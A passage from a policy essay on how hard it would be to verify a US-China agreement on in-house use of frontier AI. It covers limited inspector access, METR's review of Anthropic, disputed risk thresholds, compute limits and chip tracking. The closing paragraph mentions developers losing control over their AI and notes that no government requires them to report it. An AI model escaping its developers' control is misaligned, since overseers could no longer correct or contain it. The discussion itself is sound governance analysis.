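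Any agreement about in-house use would also be easy to break. From outside, inspectors can see a data centre, estimate its power supply and perhaps count its chips. A large training run ties up thousands of those chips for weeks, but a finished model working for its developer's staff runs on the same hardware as one that serves customers. 700 research agents look much like 700 paying users, and inspectors would need the company's logs to tell them apart.

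METR's visit to Anthropic suggests that inspectors from a rival state would get limited access. Anthropic welcomed METR and gave it internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models' scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through the visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A Chinese inspector would ask for the material that Anthropic redacted to keep it from competitors, and an American inspector in Hangzhou would ask a Chinese developer for the equivalent.

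Even cooperative parties can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two governments that distrusted each other would find such a threshold harder to police.

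A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on use, and Tadepalli thinks his results favour rules that restrict research compute. Inspectors would still have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, which is similar to the check Anthropic dropped. They would also need access to data centres in other countries, since Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asia. The chip-tracking tags Alexander describes could confirm where a chip is, and perhaps what it is used for, if both governments trusted them.

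Dodge and Hochberg's warning that Beijing would ignore an AI treaty applies most strongly to in-house use of frontier AI. It applies less to the incident channel, which needs no inspectors because each government would report what it learned at home. But neither government can count on learning much, because neither is known to require developers to report a loss of control over their AI.
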